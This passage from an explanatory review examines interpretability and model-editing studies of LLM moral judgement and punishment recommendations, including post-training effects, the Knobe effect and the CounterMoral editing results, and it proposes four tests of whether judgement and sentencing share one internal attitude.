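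Post-training also changed how much steering along these directions affected the answers. The effect was more than three times as large in the post-trained Llama 3.1-8B as in its base version, but two to four times smaller in the post-trained Qwen models. If the same is true of judgements about offenders, post-training could strengthen the link between moral judgement and recommended punishment in one company's models and weaken it in another's, even if both companies' models had learned the underlying judgement in pre-training.

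In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) studied how models judge whether someone caused harm intentionally, which often affects punishment. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, even when the person responsible did not care about it either way. This is known as the Knobe effect. The researchers gave 80 scenarios to base and post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The base models rated harmful and helpful side effects as about equally intentional, while the post-trained models rated the harmful ones as more intentional.

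Replacing the activations at one critical layer of a post-trained model with those from its base version removed the effect. This suggests that post-training had made the badness of an outcome influence judgements about someone's state of mind. Alternatively, the base models may have been poor at using the rating scale, as the pre-trained Gemma was in Wu and Shi's study of malice and virtue. In that case, the replacement may have made the ratings less meaningful instead of correcting a bias.

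### Editing one judgement

Researchers can also change one of a model's judgements and see what else changes. Ripa and Davies (2026) did this in *CounterMoral* with 1,200 descriptions of specific acts, mainly using GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019. In one example, they changed the model's description of cheating on an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They then tested the new judgement with rewordings of the act, such as "committing academic dishonesty", and of the verb, such as "showcases" instead of "demonstrates".

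They compared five methods:

- Fine-tuning retrains one layer of the model.
- LoRA trains a small set of extra parameters that work alongside the model.
- ROME rewrites an association stored in one layer.
- SERAC sends relevant prompts to a second model.
- IKE adds examples of the new judgement to the prompt.

The table shows how well the new judgement held in each case, where 1 is a perfect score.

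| Method | Original wording | Act reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

ROME almost always changed the judgement for the original wording, but the change usually didn't carry over when the researchers reworded the act. Ripa and Davies think this is because ROME ties the edit to the words that describe the act. The model had learned to complete a sentence differently without forming a new opinion of cheating. LoRA's changes carried over far better, though the reworded prompts still described the same act.

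A real change of attitude should affect related judgements too. A teacher who came to see cheating as creative would probably punish it less, and might also become more tolerant of copied essays. Ripa and Davies treated any spread to similar acts as an error and found almost none, although they consider their measure of it limited. They did not ask about penalties, and SERAC and IKE would be poor methods for testing whether those change too, because SERAC answers with a different model and IKE only changes the prompt.

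### Four tests of the three views

Four experiments could help show whether a model is forming values or reporting rules. Each would ask the model to judge the offender in one conversation and recommend a penalty in another.

Four tests could help show whether a model's moral judgement and its recommended punishment draw on the same thing inside the model. The first changes the statute but not the act, for example by stating in the prompt that the maximum sentence for burglary has fallen from ten years to two. The second invents an offence, such as moving another family's tide bell in a fictional harbour town where no court has ever sentenced anyone for it. The third edits the model's evaluation of the offender but not the facts of the case. The fourth compares a base model with its post-trained version.

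| Test | One attitude produces both answers | The model reports learned rules | The model keeps its judgement out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the statute | Ratings stay the same. Within the new limit, the man it judges worse still gets longer. | Ratings stay the same. Sentences follow the new law and the usual adjustments. | Ratings stay the same. Both men get the same new sentence. |
| Invent an offence | Penalties follow the ratings of each offender. | Penalties resemble those for the nearest familiar offence, or vary erratically. | Ratings differ between offenders, but penalties depend on the offence. |
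| Edit the evaluation | The rating and the penalty both change. | Only the rating changes. | Only the rating changes, and the model says it would be unfair to punish on that basis. |
| Compare base and post-trained models | If post-training changes the ratings, the penalties change with them. | The base model already links them. Post-training can change the ratings alone. | If post-training taught the restraint, penalties follow ratings less closely afterwards. |

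The statute test is informative only if the new law leaves the model enough discretion to give the two men different sentences. An invented offence gives the model less to copy, but moving a tide bell resembles both theft and endangering ships. Several invented offences that resemble different real ones would make it easier to tell whether the model was copying a penalty from one of them.

Editing the evaluation is the most direct test of the one-attitude view. It would need the laptop's price as a control, in case the edit made everything seem worse. Comparing base and post-trained models is the least decisive test, because either stage of training could produce an attitude or a rule.

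Researchers have run parts of two of these tests. Tak and colleagues steered a model towards anger, and it recommended harsher punishment. This came closest to editing the evaluation, but anger is not a judgement of a particular offender. Ripa and Davies edited judgements of acts and did not measure penalties. The comparisons of base and post-trained models by Yu, Liga, Raimondi and their colleagues covered moral directions, attention heads and ratings of intent. None of these comparisons set ratings of an offender against the sentence recommended for the same offender.

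Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a test loosely related to the statute test in *Law in Silico*. They had two models play 10,000 people with backgrounds drawn from the statistics of four countries, and asked whether each person would take part in the sex trade. The trade is illegal in two of the countries and legal under regulation in the other two. With Qwen2.5-72B, participation rates were 1.5% and 0.07% where it was illegal, and 1.9% and 4.6% where it was legal. A Llama model also gave lower rates in both countries where it was illegal.

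The countries differed in income, religion and other respects as well as in law. The models also played the role of a person deciding whether to break the law, rather than judging or sentencing someone who had broken it.

The sentencing experiments by Tak and colleagues, Wu and the Haifa researchers used familiar kinds of crime, so their results cannot replace the invented-offence test. Because that test and the statute test need only written prompts, researchers could run both on the strongest closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot examine.
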